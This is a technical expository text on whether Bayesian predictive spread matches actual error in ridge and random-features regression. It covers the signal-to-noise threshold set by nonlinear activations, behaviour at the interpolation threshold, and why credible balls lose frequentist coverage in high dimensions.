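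The spread ranks new inputs by how well the training inputs cover them. This helps when errors come mainly from missing data, but little when some regions are noisier or harder to model than others. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* likewise equates the posterior variance at an input with the expected error there only for a matched prior.

In the isotropic case, the spread is nearly useless for choosing which predictions to check, because it barely varies between inputs. Popa and colleagues show that the spread at a random test input differs from its average by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. In the worked example, with 400 examples, 800 weights and the best penalty, the average spread exactly matches the average squared error, at 0.640. But the spread has a standard deviation across inputs of only about 0.04, while the squared errors have a standard deviation of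 about 0.9.

The spread varies more across new inputs when the training inputs are correlated or clustered, because some new inputs then lie in well-covered regions and others do not. In a trained network, the labels also affect the spread indirectly, because training shapes the features $\phi(x)$. But if the modeller freezes those features and puts a Bayesian ridge regression on top, the same formula applies to the last layer. Two inputs with the same features get the same spread, even if the network is accurate on one and wrong on the other.

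## Wide random-features networks and the signal-to-noise threshold

In isotropic ridge regression, a modeller can always make the spread match the error by choosing the penalty that gives the right noise-to-signal ratio. With a nonlinear hidden layer, this is not always possible. Baek and colleagues study the simplest case, the *random-features model*, a two-layer network in which the first layer is random and only the output weights are trained. If the network is very wide, the best penalty makes the spread match the error only when the data are noisy enough. On cleaner data, the spread exceeds the error at every penalty.

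### The model and its predictive variance

The network has $d$ inputs and $N$ random features, and it learns from $n$ examples. Its output is

$$f_a(x) = \sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,h\!\left(\theta_j^\top x/\sqrt d\right),$$

where $h$ is the activation function, the $\theta_j$ are random and the $a_j$ are the trained weights. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_a(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{N\lambda}{d}\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

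The inputs have no preferred direction, and $d$, $N$ and $n$ grow together with fixed ratios. Suppose for now that the true function is linear, $f(x)=\beta^\top x$. The signal strength is $s^2=\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho = s^2/\sigma^2$.

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the error of this network exactly in the limit. Baek and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the output weights and added the matching calculation for the predictive variance. If the assumed noise variance is $\sigma_a^2$, the penalty above corresponds to a prior variance of

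$$v=\frac{\sigma_a^2\,d}{nN\lambda}$$

on each weight. (Their paper prints $\lambda$ in the numerator, and a follow-up, Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, repeats this. A larger penalty has to mean a narrower prior, so $\lambda$ belongs in the denominator.)

Let the marginal likelihood set $\sigma_a^2$ while $\lambda$ stays fixed. The fitted value is then the minimum of the training objective, and Mei and Montanari have a formula for its limit. It equals $c\,\big(\sigma^2+s^2/(1+q)\big)$, where $c$ and $q$ are positive numbers that depend on the activation, the penalty and the ratios $N/d$ and $n/d$. To get the predictive variance, multiply this by one plus the posterior variance of the function in units of the assumed noise. That factor tends to $1/c$, which leaves

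$$\text{predictive variance} = \sigma^2+\frac{s^2}{1+q}.$$

The last term is the *net spread*, the predictive variance minus the true noise variance, which Baek and colleagues compare with the error. The posterior spread is instead the predictive variance minus the noise variance the model *assumes*, and the difference between the two spreads is large in this model.

The net spread rises with $\lambda$ because $q$ falls as the penalty grows. Baek and colleagues prove this, although a sentence in their discussion states the opposite.

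When examples far outnumber features, the net spread and the error agree as $\lambda$ goes to zero. When features far outnumber examples, they agree at the best penalty only if $\rho$ is below a critical value. When $N=n$, the error grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, while the net spread stays finite.

### Why a nonlinear layer sets a minimum noise level

The critical value comes from the activation function. For a standard Gaussian input $z$, any activation can be written as

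$$h(z)=\mu_0+\mu_1z+\text{remainder},$$

where the remainder is uncorrelated with $z$ and has variance $\mu_*^2$. Mei and Montanari show that the limiting error stays the same if independent Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every feature and every input, replaces the remainder. Their informal explanation is that random directions in high dimensions are almost orthogonal, so the remainders of different features are almost uncorrelated.

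A very wide network adds up a great many of these remainders. Under the prior, the sum is a random function whose values at different inputs are almost uncorrelated, so its value at one training example carries no information about its value anywhere else. Independent label noise has the same property. In fitting the linear part of the function, the model therefore has two sources of noise, the assumed label noise $\sigma_a^2$ and the remainder, whose variance is $Nv\mu_*^2$. The linear part has prior variance $Nv\mu_1^2$. The assumed noise-to-signal ratio is then

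$$r=\frac{\sigma_a^2+Nv\mu_*^2}{Nv\mu_1^2}=\frac{\mu_*^2+(n/d)\,\lambda}{\mu_1^2}.$$

A modeller can lower $\lambda$ to zero, but $r$ cannot fall below $\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$. Mei and Montanari call this effect "self-induced" regularisation.

This leaves linear regression with $d$ weights, $n$ examples and a ridge penalty of $(d/n)\,r$. The net spread has the same formula as the spread of a ridge model given the signal strength, so the earlier result applies, and the net spread minus the error has the same sign as $r-1/\rho$.

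Mei and Montanari's formulas give the same answer by a different route. In the wide limit $q=-\omega$, where $\omega$ is the negative root of a quadratic that simplifies to

$$r\,\omega^2+\left(\frac nd-1-r\right)\omega-\frac nd=0 .$$

They also show that the error is smallest when $\omega$ solves this equation with $1/\rho$ in place of $r$. The best penalty therefore makes $r=1/\rho$, if it can. Since $r$ is at least $\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$, this is possible only when

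$$\rho\le\rho_\star=\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_*^2}.$$

Their own expression for $\rho_\star$ contains $n/d$, but it cancels once the quadratic is substituted in, so more data do not move the threshold. Above it, the best penalty is zero, $r$ is still too high and the net spread exceeds the error. (The formal statement of this result in their paper has the two cases reversed, but the text and the proof are right.)

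For the ReLU activation, which outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $\mu_1^2=0.25$ and $\mu_*^2=1/4-1/(2\pi)\approx0.091$. The critical signal-to-noise ratio is about 2.75. The error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, is closer to linear and has a critical ratio of about 10.6.

A purely linear activation has no remainder and so no threshold, but it also lacks the built-in noise that keeps the error from diverging. Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, find that without a penalty the error of such a network diverges when $n=d$, however many features it has. Nonlinear features avoid this divergence because they keep the small eigenvalues of the feature matrix away from zero.

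### A worked example with ReLU features

Suppose a building forecaster has $d=100$ uncorrelated inputs and $n=300$ past days of data, so $n/d=3$. The network is much wider than either $n$ or $d$, the signal strength is 1 and the penalty is close to zero. The formulas give the following values.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise variance | Error | Predictive variance | Net spread | Error ÷ net spread |
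|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.345 | 0.145 | 0.64 |
| 2.75 | 0.363 | 0.145 | 0.508 | 0.145 | 1.0 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 1.64 | 5.14 | 0.145 | 11.3 |

The net spread is the same in every row because each extra unit of label noise adds exactly one unit to the predictive variance, and subtracting the true noise removes it. But each unit of noise also raises the fitted function's error, here by 0.32, and the predictive variance does not account for this increase. The net spread and the error cross at the threshold because $r$ is then exactly $1/\rho$.

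In the last row the error is larger than 1, so the network does worse than one that always predicts the average. A penalty helps a great deal. The best value is

$$\lambda=\frac dn\left(\frac{\mu_1^2}{\rho}-\mu_*^2\right)\approx0.39,$$

and it brings both the error and the net spread to 0.653. In the first two rows the same formula gives a negative penalty, so zero is the best the modeller can do. Without noise, the variance is then about five times the squared error. An artificially narrowed or "cold" posterior would come closer to the error in that case.

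These comparisons subtract the true noise variance, which a user doesn't normally know. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, a network with more features than examples fits the training labels perfectly, so its fitted noise variance also goes to zero, and the model counts all of its predictive variance as uncertainty about the weights. At $\rho=1/5$ this posterior spread is 5.14, of which 5 is actually label noise, while the error is 1.64. The model is therefore overconfident by a factor of 11 if the user subtracts the true noise, and underconfident by a factor of 3 if the user relies on the model's own posterior spread.

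The best penalty does not fix this completely. At $\rho=1/5$ it gives a predictive variance of 5.653, which correctly equals the noise plus the error. But the model's label noise is 4.64 rather than the true 5, so its posterior spread is 1.02, while the error is 0.653. The difference of 0.36 is the prior variance of the remainder. The data provide no information about this part of the function at new inputs, and its true value is zero.

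For someone who only needs intervals for new labels, the division matters less. Even with almost no penalty, the predictive variance at $\rho=1/5$ is 5.14, not far below the total squared error on new labels, 6.64. If the noise is Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 92% of new labels. That small miscalibration gives little sign that the error is two and a half times what it would be with the best penalty.

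### Signal, noise and nonlinear targets

When $n$ and $N$ are proportional to $d$, the random-features model can learn only the linear part of the target. Mei and Montanari model the nonlinear part as a random function with no preferred direction and prove that it affects the fit exactly as extra label noise would. The denominator of $\rho$ therefore includes its variance as well as that of the label noise.

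The simulations testing this used 300 examples with 100 inputs each and three targets. One target was linear in the first input, with noise of variance 0.5. The other two had no noise, but each included a quadratic term of variance 0.5. The formula predicts the same error curve for all three as the number of features varies, and the simulated errors were very close to it, even though the quadratic terms were fixed functions that the theorem doesn't cover.

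All three targets have $\rho=2$, which is below the ReLU threshold. A modeller with clean labels could therefore still be in the noisy regime, where a penalty of zero would make the net spread too small. The labels of a single dataset aren't enough to distinguish label noise from the nonlinear part of the target, but the difference matters for interpretation. The nonlinear part is an error in the predicted function, so it appears in full in both the error and the net spread, whereas label noise affects them only through the fit.

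### Finite width and the interpolation threshold

The wide limit requires $N$ to be much larger than $n$. With fewer features, the error also depends on which features the network drew. In *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020) separate the average prediction over draws from the variation between draws, for Gaussian features on a fixed training set. With a positive penalty, the average prediction is close to that of an infinitely wide model with a larger penalty, and this effective penalty falls towards the nominal one as the width grows. With no penalty and at least as many features as examples, the average prediction is exactly that of the infinitely wide model, so all the extra error comes from variation between draws.

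Their formula for that variation gives a simple result in the limit of no penalty:

$$\text{error}(N)=\text{error}(\infty)+\text{predictive variance}\times\frac{n}{N-n},\qquad N>n .$$

Mei and Montanari's formulas give the same values. For the worked example, these are as follows.

| Features per example | Error, no noise | Error, ρ = 5 | Error, ρ = 1/5 | Net spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.437 | 6.78 | 0.145 |
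| 10 | 0.044 | 0.131 | 2.21 | 0.145 |
| No limit | 0.028 | 0.092 | 1.64 | 0.145 |

Widening the network reduces the error in every column, but the net spread doesn't change. Without a penalty, the spread depends only on the smaller of $N/d$ and $n/d$, so it is constant once there are more features than examples. The posterior treats the random first layer as known, so it describes uncertainty about the output weights given those features and leaves out the possibility that a different draw of the first layer would have produced a different function.

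At $\rho=5$, how closely the net spread matches the error depends on the network's width. With ten features per example, the two are close, with an error of 0.131 and a net spread of 0.145. With two features per example, the error would be three times the net spread, and in an extremely wide network it would be about two thirds of the net spread. A modeller who finds that the spread is right at one width therefore can't assume that it will be right at another.

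The error formula diverges as $N$ approaches $n$, the *interpolation threshold*, where the network has just enough features to fit every label exactly. Some combinations of features then barely vary across the training examples, and fitting the labels requires very large weights on them. These weights produce large errors at new inputs. With $N=n$ and no label noise, the error given by Mei and Montanari's formulas rises from 0.58 to 4.8 as $\lambda$ decreases from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, while the net spread falls slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

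The predictive variance is the fitted noise variance times a factor for uncertainty about the weights. At $N=n$, both this factor and the error grow like $1/\sqrt\lambda$ as $\lambda$ shrinks. But the network also fits the training labels more closely, so the fitted noise variance shrinks like $\sqrt\lambda$. The two effects cancel, and the predictive variance does not grow with the error. Keeping the noise variance fixed would not give a useful warning of large error either. Reducing $\lambda$ toward zero would then widen the prior without limit, so the spread would diverge for every $N\ge n$, including widths at which the error is small.

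People disagree about whether bias or variance causes the peak, largely because they define the terms differently. Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise, so they count anything that depends on the particular inputs and features as bias, and they find that both bias and variance diverge. Rocks and Mehta average over training sets and find that only the variance diverges in their linear-feature model. The total error and its mismatch with the spread are the same under both definitions.

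This distinction matters for the follow-up by Caprio and colleagues. They replace the Gaussian prior and likelihood with sets of distributions, in which a fraction of the probability can be placed anywhere, and derive bounds on the predictive variance. They show that if the original predictive variance peaks at some width, the bounds peak at the same width. This result assumes that a peak exists at $N=n$. Their simulation shows a peak in the variance of the *fitted prediction* across datasets and random features, but the posterior predictive variance has no such peak in the limit of small penalties.

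The bounds from Caprio and colleagues are also too narrow to cover the mismatch between predictive variance and squared error. At their highest plotted contamination level of 20%, with a standard cut-off at three standard deviations, the bounds run from 0.8 to about 1.4 times the original variance. In the worked example with two features per example and $\rho=1/5$, the squared error on new labels is 2.3 times the predictive variance, and the ratio grows without limit as $N$ approaches $n$. In another experiment, they added large outliers to a share of the training labels and fitted the network without a penalty. The error peak stayed at $N=n$ but became much higher as the share grew.

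Mei and Montanari's plots show that the peak in the error shrinks as the penalty $\lambda$ increases, and that with the best penalty at each width the error falls steadily as features are added. A modeller who has tuned the penalty properly is therefore unlikely to see a divergence. But someone who trains close to zero training loss with roughly as many trainable parameters as examples can't rely on the predictive spread to reveal one.

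### Many more examples than features

When $n$ is much larger than $N$, the data determine the output weights almost completely and the posterior spread goes to zero. The error stays above zero because a limited number of random features can't represent even a linear function exactly. With three ReLU features per input and unlimited data, the error is 0.145 as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

The predictive variance still includes this error. The network has too few weights to fit every label, so its inability to represent the target shows up in the training residuals. The fitted noise variance is then the true noise, plus the error, plus the penalty term in the training objective:

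$$\text{net spread}-\text{error}=\frac{N\lambda}{d}\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which explains the agreement that Baek and colleagues find in this regime. With a positive penalty, the net spread is too large.

So the predictive variance is right, but the model attributes all of the error to label noise and none to the weights. The wide network with almost no penalty does the opposite. In both cases, a user who splits the predictive variance into "data noise" and "model uncertainty" would draw the wrong conclusion about whether to collect more data. More data cannot help the narrow network, because its error comes from having too few features. It would help the wide network, but would reduce only part of its reported model uncertainty.

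### Choosing the penalty from the data

The penalty need not be near zero, because maximizing the marginal likelihood can set $\lambda$ as well as the noise variance. In the isotropic ridge model, this recovers the true ratio. The same holds for the wide network, which reduces to that model, but only below the threshold, where the fitted penalty would approach the value at which net spread equals error. Above the threshold, the marginal likelihood keeps increasing as $r$ falls towards $1/\rho$, but $r$ reaches its minimum first. The procedure would therefore choose $\lambda=0$ and leave the spread too large. Avoiding this requires changing the model, for instance by using an activation closer to linear or by adding the raw inputs as features with their own prior variance.

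Results for classification give some independent evidence on how much the choice of criterion matters. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analyse random features with two classes, where the labels follow a logistic model with added noise. They measure calibration at 75% confidence, which is the gap between 75% and the average true probability among cases where the classifier reports 75%. They calculate this gap exactly for large networks and check the results in simulations with 200 inputs.

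Without a penalty, the classifier is overconfident at every width, and most overconfident at the interpolation threshold, which for classification is the point at which the features can separate the two classes perfectly. At that threshold, cases with 75% confidence have a true probability of only 50%, no better than chance. Choosing the penalty that gives the fewest misclassifications removes the peak in error but not the peak in overconfidence. Maximising the marginal likelihood and averaging over the posterior gives a calibration gap close to zero at every width, with slightly more misclassifications.

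This differs from regression, where below the threshold one penalty gives both the lowest error and a matching spread. The likely reason is that misclassification depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. Doubling all the weights makes every prediction more confident without changing any classifications, so the error rate can't be used to find the right scale, whereas squared error penalises a wrong one. Tuning a classifier for accuracy therefore gives less reason to trust its confidence than tuning a regression model for squared error.

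### What fixed features leave out

Real networks learn their first layers, which is the most serious limit on applying these numbers to them. A trained layer can make a nonlinear target nearly linear in the features, which random features at this scale cannot do. That would raise the effective signal-to-noise ratio and change the quantities that set the minimum of $r$. The value of 2.75 depends on random first-layer weights, so it should not be used as a threshold for a trained ReLU network. Clarté and colleagues also name the lack of feature learning as a limitation of their analysis.

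The closest practical counterpart is Bayesian ridge regression on a trained network's frozen features, known as a *Bayesian last layer*. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) describes it as a common and computationally attractive choice. The limiting formulas do not apply to it directly, because trained features are correlated and align with the target in ways that random ones do not. Because the features were learned from the same labels, the training residuals are likely to be too small, and a noise variance fitted to them would be too low.

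The restriction to linear targets is less fundamental, because it comes from taking $n$ and $N$ proportional to $d$. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) lets both grow as powers of $d$ and proves that, for squared loss with a ridge penalty, the error still matches that of a simpler model with Gaussian features. With more data and features, the network can learn polynomials of higher degree, and the part of the activation beyond that degree would presumably act as the built-in noise. The threshold would then be higher, because less of the activation is left over. But the theorem covers only the error, and the corresponding result for the spread would need a separate proof.

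The results also depend on two less obvious assumptions. First, the results for small penalties take $d$ to infinity before taking $\lambda$ to zero. Mei and Montanari expect a network trained with exactly zero penalty to behave the same way, but they leave the proof to future work. Second, the inputs have no preferred direction, whereas a building's temperature, humidity and past consumption are correlated. With correlated inputs, as in ridge regression, the signal-to-noise ratio alone no longer determines whether the spread is too large or too small.

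## Why agreement on average does not give valid intervals

In a wide random-features network with enough noise, one choice of penalty makes the average spread equal the average error. This equality does not guarantee that the model's 95% credible sets contain the truth 95% of the time. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that coverage when there are few parameters and plenty of data. With many parameters, the averages can agree to within 10% while a 95% credible set misses the truth almost every time.

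### A credible ball in the simplest case

Suppose an analyst has one reading from each of $p$ buildings and wants to estimate all $p$ deviations from the norm. The readings are $Y_i = \beta_i + \varepsilon_i$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior on each $\beta_i$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The posterior for each building has mean $wY_i$ and variance $w\sigma^2$, where

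$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

is the shrinkage factor (not the weights $w$ of earlier sections). A *credible ball* contains every list of deviations whose total squared distance from the estimate is below a cutoff. It amounts to a claim about the average squared error over all the buildings or, in regression, over all inputs.

The cutoff comes from the posterior distribution of the squared distance $T = \sum_i(\beta_i - wY_i)^2$. Under the posterior, $T$ is $w\sigma^2$ times a chi-squared variable with $p$ degrees of freedom, so its mean is $pw\sigma^2$ and its variance is $2pw^2\sigma^4$.

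Now fix the true deviations and let the readings vary. The error for each building is $w\varepsilon_i - (1-w)\beta_i$, and summing the squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid\beta] = pw^2\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(T\mid\beta) = 2pw^4\sigma^4 + 4w^2(1-w)^2\sigma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

If the true $\beta$ has exactly the squared length expected under the prior, $\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = p\tau^2$, the squared error again has mean $pw\sigma^2$. Its variance is $w(2-w)$ times the variance under the posterior, and this factor is below 1 whenever the prior shrinks the estimate.

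The missing share, $(1-w)^2$, is the variance of the centre $\mathbb{E}[T\mid\beta]$ across truths drawn from the prior. The posterior includes this variance because the true $\beta$ is unknown. For a fixed $\beta$, that part of the uncertainty is a constant offset, which averaging over new readings does not remove. In *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, Freedman (1999) writes that "some Bayesian randomness is reinterpreted as bias". He credits Iain Johnstone with suggesting a version in which $n$ coordinates all have prior variance equal to the noise variance, which is the case $w = 1/2$.

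### When a 10% mismatch destroys coverage

Suppose $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, so $w = 1/2$ and the spread is $0.5$ per building. If the squared norm of the true deviations is 20% above its prior mean, so that $\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = 1.2p$, the error is $0.55$ per building, 10% above the spread. The nominal 95% ball then has the following coverage.

| Buildings | Signal as expected | 20% more signal |
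|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 97% | almost never |

In the last row, the chance that the interval covers the truth is below one in a hundred million. The ratio of error to spread is 1.1 in every row of the right-hand column, but the posterior for the total $T$ narrows as the number of buildings $p$ grows. Its standard deviation relative to the mean is $\sqrt{2/p}$, which is 14% for 100 buildings and 1.4% for 10,000. A 10% gap is therefore less than one standard deviation with 100 buildings, but about seven with 10,000.

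The tolerance therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt p$. With 100 buildings, coverage stays at 90% or more as long as the average error exceeds the spread by no more than about 8%. With 10,000 buildings the limit is about 0.8%, and few modellers could choose a prior that accurately.

About 8% of truths drawn from the prior have at least 20% extra signal when there are 100 buildings, but essentially none do when there are 10,000. A Bayesian could therefore correctly reply that, with 10,000 buildings, a truth like the one in the last row means the prior variance was wrong. The error would be detectable from the readings, since their average square would be 2.2 instead of 2. But the credible ball is computed with the prior variance fixed, so it does not widen when the readings are larger than expected.

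The obvious repair is to estimate the prior variance from the readings. In this model the marginal likelihood is highest when $\tau^2+\sigma^2$ equals the average squared reading, and the expected spread then equals the expected error (provided the estimate of $\tau^2$ is positive). Coverage improves greatly but doesn't reach 95%. With the noise variance known and equal to 1, write $u$ for 1 divided by the average squared reading. Some algebra gives

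$$T - \text{spread} = (1-2u)\sum_i(\varepsilon_i^2-1) - 2u\sum_i\beta_i\varepsilon_i .$$

When the truth has the expected size, $u$ is close to $1/2$, and the variance of this difference is about $p$. Under the posterior, it is only $p/2$. A nominal 95% ball is therefore overconfident, even though the average error and average spread agree exactly. It covers the truth about 88% of the time for large $p$, or about 90% if there is 20% more signal. This happens because the same noise affects both the error and the fitted spread. If the noise cancels part of the true deviations, the estimates are too small and the error is large. The readings also look less variable, so the fitted spread shrinks when it should grow.

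### Functions with infinitely many coordinates

The problem appeared in models for whole functions. In *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, Cox (1993) found that the coverage of many kinds of posterior region tends to be larger than the stated level, but that for almost every true function drawn from the prior, coverage falls below any positive number infinitely often as the sample grows.

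Freedman tried to clarify Cox's argument using a model with infinitely many independent coordinates. The noise variance is $1/n$, and the prior variance of coordinate $i$ falls roughly like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$. Setting $\alpha=2$ corresponds to a prior of Brownian motion, a continuous but jagged random path, and $\alpha=4$ to its integral, which is much smoother. With $\alpha=2$, the data determine the coordinates well up to about $i=\sqrt n$, and the prior dominates beyond that. The effective number of parameters therefore grows with the sample size, so the classical theorem, which assumes a fixed dimension, does not apply.

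He proves that the squared distance $T$ has a smaller variance over repeated data than under the posterior. For the Brownian prior, his formulas make the first variance exactly 7/8 of the second, and the remaining 1/8 comes from the offset. If the offset is zero, a nominal 95% ball contains the truth about 96% of the time, consistent with Cox's finding that coverage tends to be too high.

The dips in coverage come from the offset, which moves up and down as $n$ grows even though the truth stays fixed. At any one large sample size, the offset is approximately Gaussian across truths, but over an endless sequence of sample sizes it exceeds every bound in both directions. For the Brownian prior, coverage falls below 50% only if the offset is more than about 4.6 standard deviations. In the Gaussian limit, this has a probability of about two in a million at any given sample size. Dips this deep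 are therefore rare at any one sample size if the truth comes from the prior, even though they occur infinitely often in Cox's result.

Freedman also shows that the posterior distribution around the estimate and the distribution of the estimate around the truth are *orthogonal*, meaning that some set of outcomes has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. This holds for every sample size and every truth whose squared coordinates have a finite sum. In units of the posterior standard deviation, coordinate $i$ has variance 1 under the posterior but only $w_i$ over repeated data, and $w_i$ goes to zero as $i$ grows, so someone who could see all the coordinates could tell the two distributions apart with certainty. In practice, orthogonality matters less than the coverage results because it depends on coordinates that contribute almost nothing to the error.

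He also has two positive results. If the prior variances fall exponentially, the two distributions of $T$ merge in probability. Almost every coordinate is then either well determined or negligible, and the prior and the data have comparable influence on only a handful. With the Brownian prior, the distributions also merge if the distance gives less weight to later coordinates, dividing each squared error by at least $\sqrt i$. The risk of invalid intervals therefore depends less on the number of parameters than on how many directions the data only half determine, and whether the quantity of interest depends on those directions.

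### Priors that are too smooth or too rough

Freedman's coverage results apply to almost every truth drawn from the prior. Real functions needn't resemble such draws, and when they don't, the mismatch can be much larger than 10%. In *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011) found that priors smoother than the truth lead to zero coverage, while rougher priors lead to conservative coverage, with credible sets of the right order of magnitude.

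Freedman's model shows why one of the two mistakes is so much worse than the other. Suppose the true coordinates are $\beta_i = 1/i$, about as rough as Brownian motion, but the analyst assumes the smoother prior with variances $i^{-4}$. Under this prior the later coordinates are practically zero, so the estimate leaves them out and the spread doesn't include them. The error is about 9 times the spread at $n=100$ and about 80 times at $n = 10{,}000$. The ratio grows like $\sqrt n$, so more data makes the overconfidence worse.

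In the reverse case, the prior variances are $i^{-2}$ and the true coordinates are $1/i^2$. The bias becomes negligible, and the error approaches half the spread. The ball's coverage approaches 100%, but its radius is only about 40% larger than necessary. An analyst who is unsure about smoothness therefore loses much less by assuming too little of it than by assuming too much.

A prior with the right smoothness can still have the wrong scale. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) reaches the same conclusions about smooth and rough priors in a related setting, and adds that with the right smoothness, coverage depends on the size of the true parameter. In the building example, 20% more signal was enough to make the ball lose its coverage.

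In *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem*, Spokoiny and Panov (2020) warn that credible sets become unreliable when the squared bias exceeds the variance of the estimate. In the building example, the two are equal if the signal is as expected, and the squared bias is 20% larger if there is 20% more signal, so the criterion flags the right case. But the ratio of squared bias to variance doesn't measure how unreliable the ball is, because it is the same for 100 buildings, where coverage is 86%, and for 10,000, where coverage is practically zero.

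### How fast the number of parameters can grow

These examples don't show how many parameters a model can have before the classical theorem stops applying. The limit depends on the model, and the published conditions look contradictory because they measure different things.

Panov and Spokoiny (2014), in *Finite Sample Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems*, prove that the theorem holds under general conditions if $p^3/n$ goes to zero. They also give an example where it fails once $p$ reaches the order of $n^{1/3}$. In the example, $n$ counts fall into $p$ equal groups, each with its own Poisson rate, and the target is the average of the logarithms of the rates. The true rate is $1/p$ in every group, so a group has about $n/p^2$ events in total. The posterior centre and the maximum-likelihood estimate then differ by

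$$\tfrac12\sqrt{p^3/n}$$

posterior standard deviations. (The theorem as printed leaves out the square root, but the simulations include it, and a direct calculation confirms it.) With a million counts and 100 groups, the difference is half a standard deviation.

In this case the maximum-likelihood estimate is wrong. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of a noisy count is too low on average, and averaging over groups reduces the noise but not the bias. The posterior mean removes almost all of this bias. With a million counts and 100 groups, the 95% credible interval covers the truth about 95% of the time, while an interval of the same width around the maximum-likelihood estimate covers it about 92% of the time. The theorem can therefore fail while the credible interval remains valid, because the theorem requires the posterior to agree with a particular estimate that may be poor.

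The exponent of $1/3$ also depends on the rate falling as groups are added. If the true rate were 1 regardless of the number of groups, the same calculation would give a difference of $p/(2\sqrt n)$ standard deviations, and the intervals would start to fail at $p \approx \sqrt n$. This is consistent with Katsevich's condition, $n \gg p^2$, which improved on the earlier $n \gg p^3$. Katsevich's condition also includes a model-dependent factor that can grow with the dimension. When the parameters are the probabilities of $p+1$ categories, this factor is at least $\sqrt p$, so the requirement is again at least $n \gg p^3$.

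Linear regression with Gaussian noise is the most favourable case, because the likelihood is exactly Gaussian and only the prior can cause a discrepancy. According to *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors*, the number of weights can in this case be as large as the number of examples, provided that the prior is flat enough. A Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction must have a variance much larger than $\sqrt p$ times the noise variance. With 10,000 buildings that means much more than 100 times, whereas the worked example used a ratio of 1. Such a flat prior hardly shrinks the estimate, so the ball's coverage is close to 95%, but the analyst loses the benefit of the prior and the average error rises from 0.5 per building to nearly 1.

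The condition is stricter still when the noise variance is unknown. *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (Yano and Kato, 2018) bounds the gap between actual and stated coverage for credible rectangles, which limit every coefficient at once. One term in the bound is the relative uncertainty about the noise variance multiplied by $p\log n$. With $n$ examples, that uncertainty is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is useful only if $p$ is well below $\sqrt n$. The exact condition is that $p^2(\log n)^3$ is small compared to $n$, whereas earlier results required $p^3$ to be small compared to $n$.

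All of these conditions require at least as many examples as parameters, so none of them covers an overparameterised network.

### Fluctuations in random-features networks

Baek and colleagues simulated random-features regression to look for similar effects. They drew 10,000 values each of the error and the net spread, for a linear target with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. Both histograms looked Gaussian, but they hardly overlapped near the interpolation threshold.

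The paper compares this near-separation with Freedman's orthogonality, but the likely cause is simpler. The error peaks at the threshold and the net spread does not, so the centres of the two histograms are far apart. In Freedman's model, by contrast, the average distance is the same under both distributions for a typical truth, and the distributions differ in how individual coordinates vary.

They also describe Freedman's theorem as showing that the posterior variance fluctuates "with a variance strictly smaller than that of the frequentist risk". Freedman found the reverse for the squared distance, whose variance is larger under the posterior. The confusion may come from comparing the posterior mean of the squared distance with its whole posterior distribution. In Freedman's model the mean does not depend on the data, so it doesn't fluctuate. His theorem concerns the whole distribution,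 which sets the size of a credible ball. The histograms show only how the mean varies across datasets, so they can't determine the ball's coverage.

Baek and colleagues conjecture from the simulations that the error and the predictive variance, each with its mean subtracted and then multiplied by the input dimension $d$, converge to Gaussian distributions. They also conjecture that the predictive variance fluctuates less than the error when there are no more features than examples, that the two distributions are nearly orthogonal when there are as many features as examples, and that the two quantities have fluctuations of the same order in very wide networks. They leave the proofs to future work.

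The Gaussian shape is plausible, but the multiplier $d$ looks too large when the labels are noisy. Given the inputs and features, the fitted noise variance is a quadratic function of the $n$ label errors, divided by $n$. With a positive penalty, its standard deviation is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as for an ordinary average. Since $n$ is proportional to $d$, the right multiplier would be $\sqrt d$. A multiplier of $d$ is typical of quantities that depend only on the eigenvalues of a random matrix, which vary unusually little.

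The size of the fluctuations matters because the tolerance for mismatch in the building example also shrank like $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension. If the limits of error and spread differ by any fixed percentage, coverage goes to 0% or 100% as $d$ grows, so formulas for those limits can show that a ball will fail. If the limits are equal, coverage depends on differences of order $1/\sqrt d$, which the formulas leave out.

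### Intervals for single predictions

Most users of a trained model want an interval for one prediction at a time, which is much easier to get right than the ball. In the building example with 20% more signal, if the deviations are Gaussian across buildings, the 95% interval for an individual building covers its deviation about 94% of the time, averaged over buildings. This holds for both 100 and 10,000 buildings. A 10% error in the variance changes the width of a single interval only slightly, but the ball fails because it combines thousands of these small mismatches, all in the same direction.

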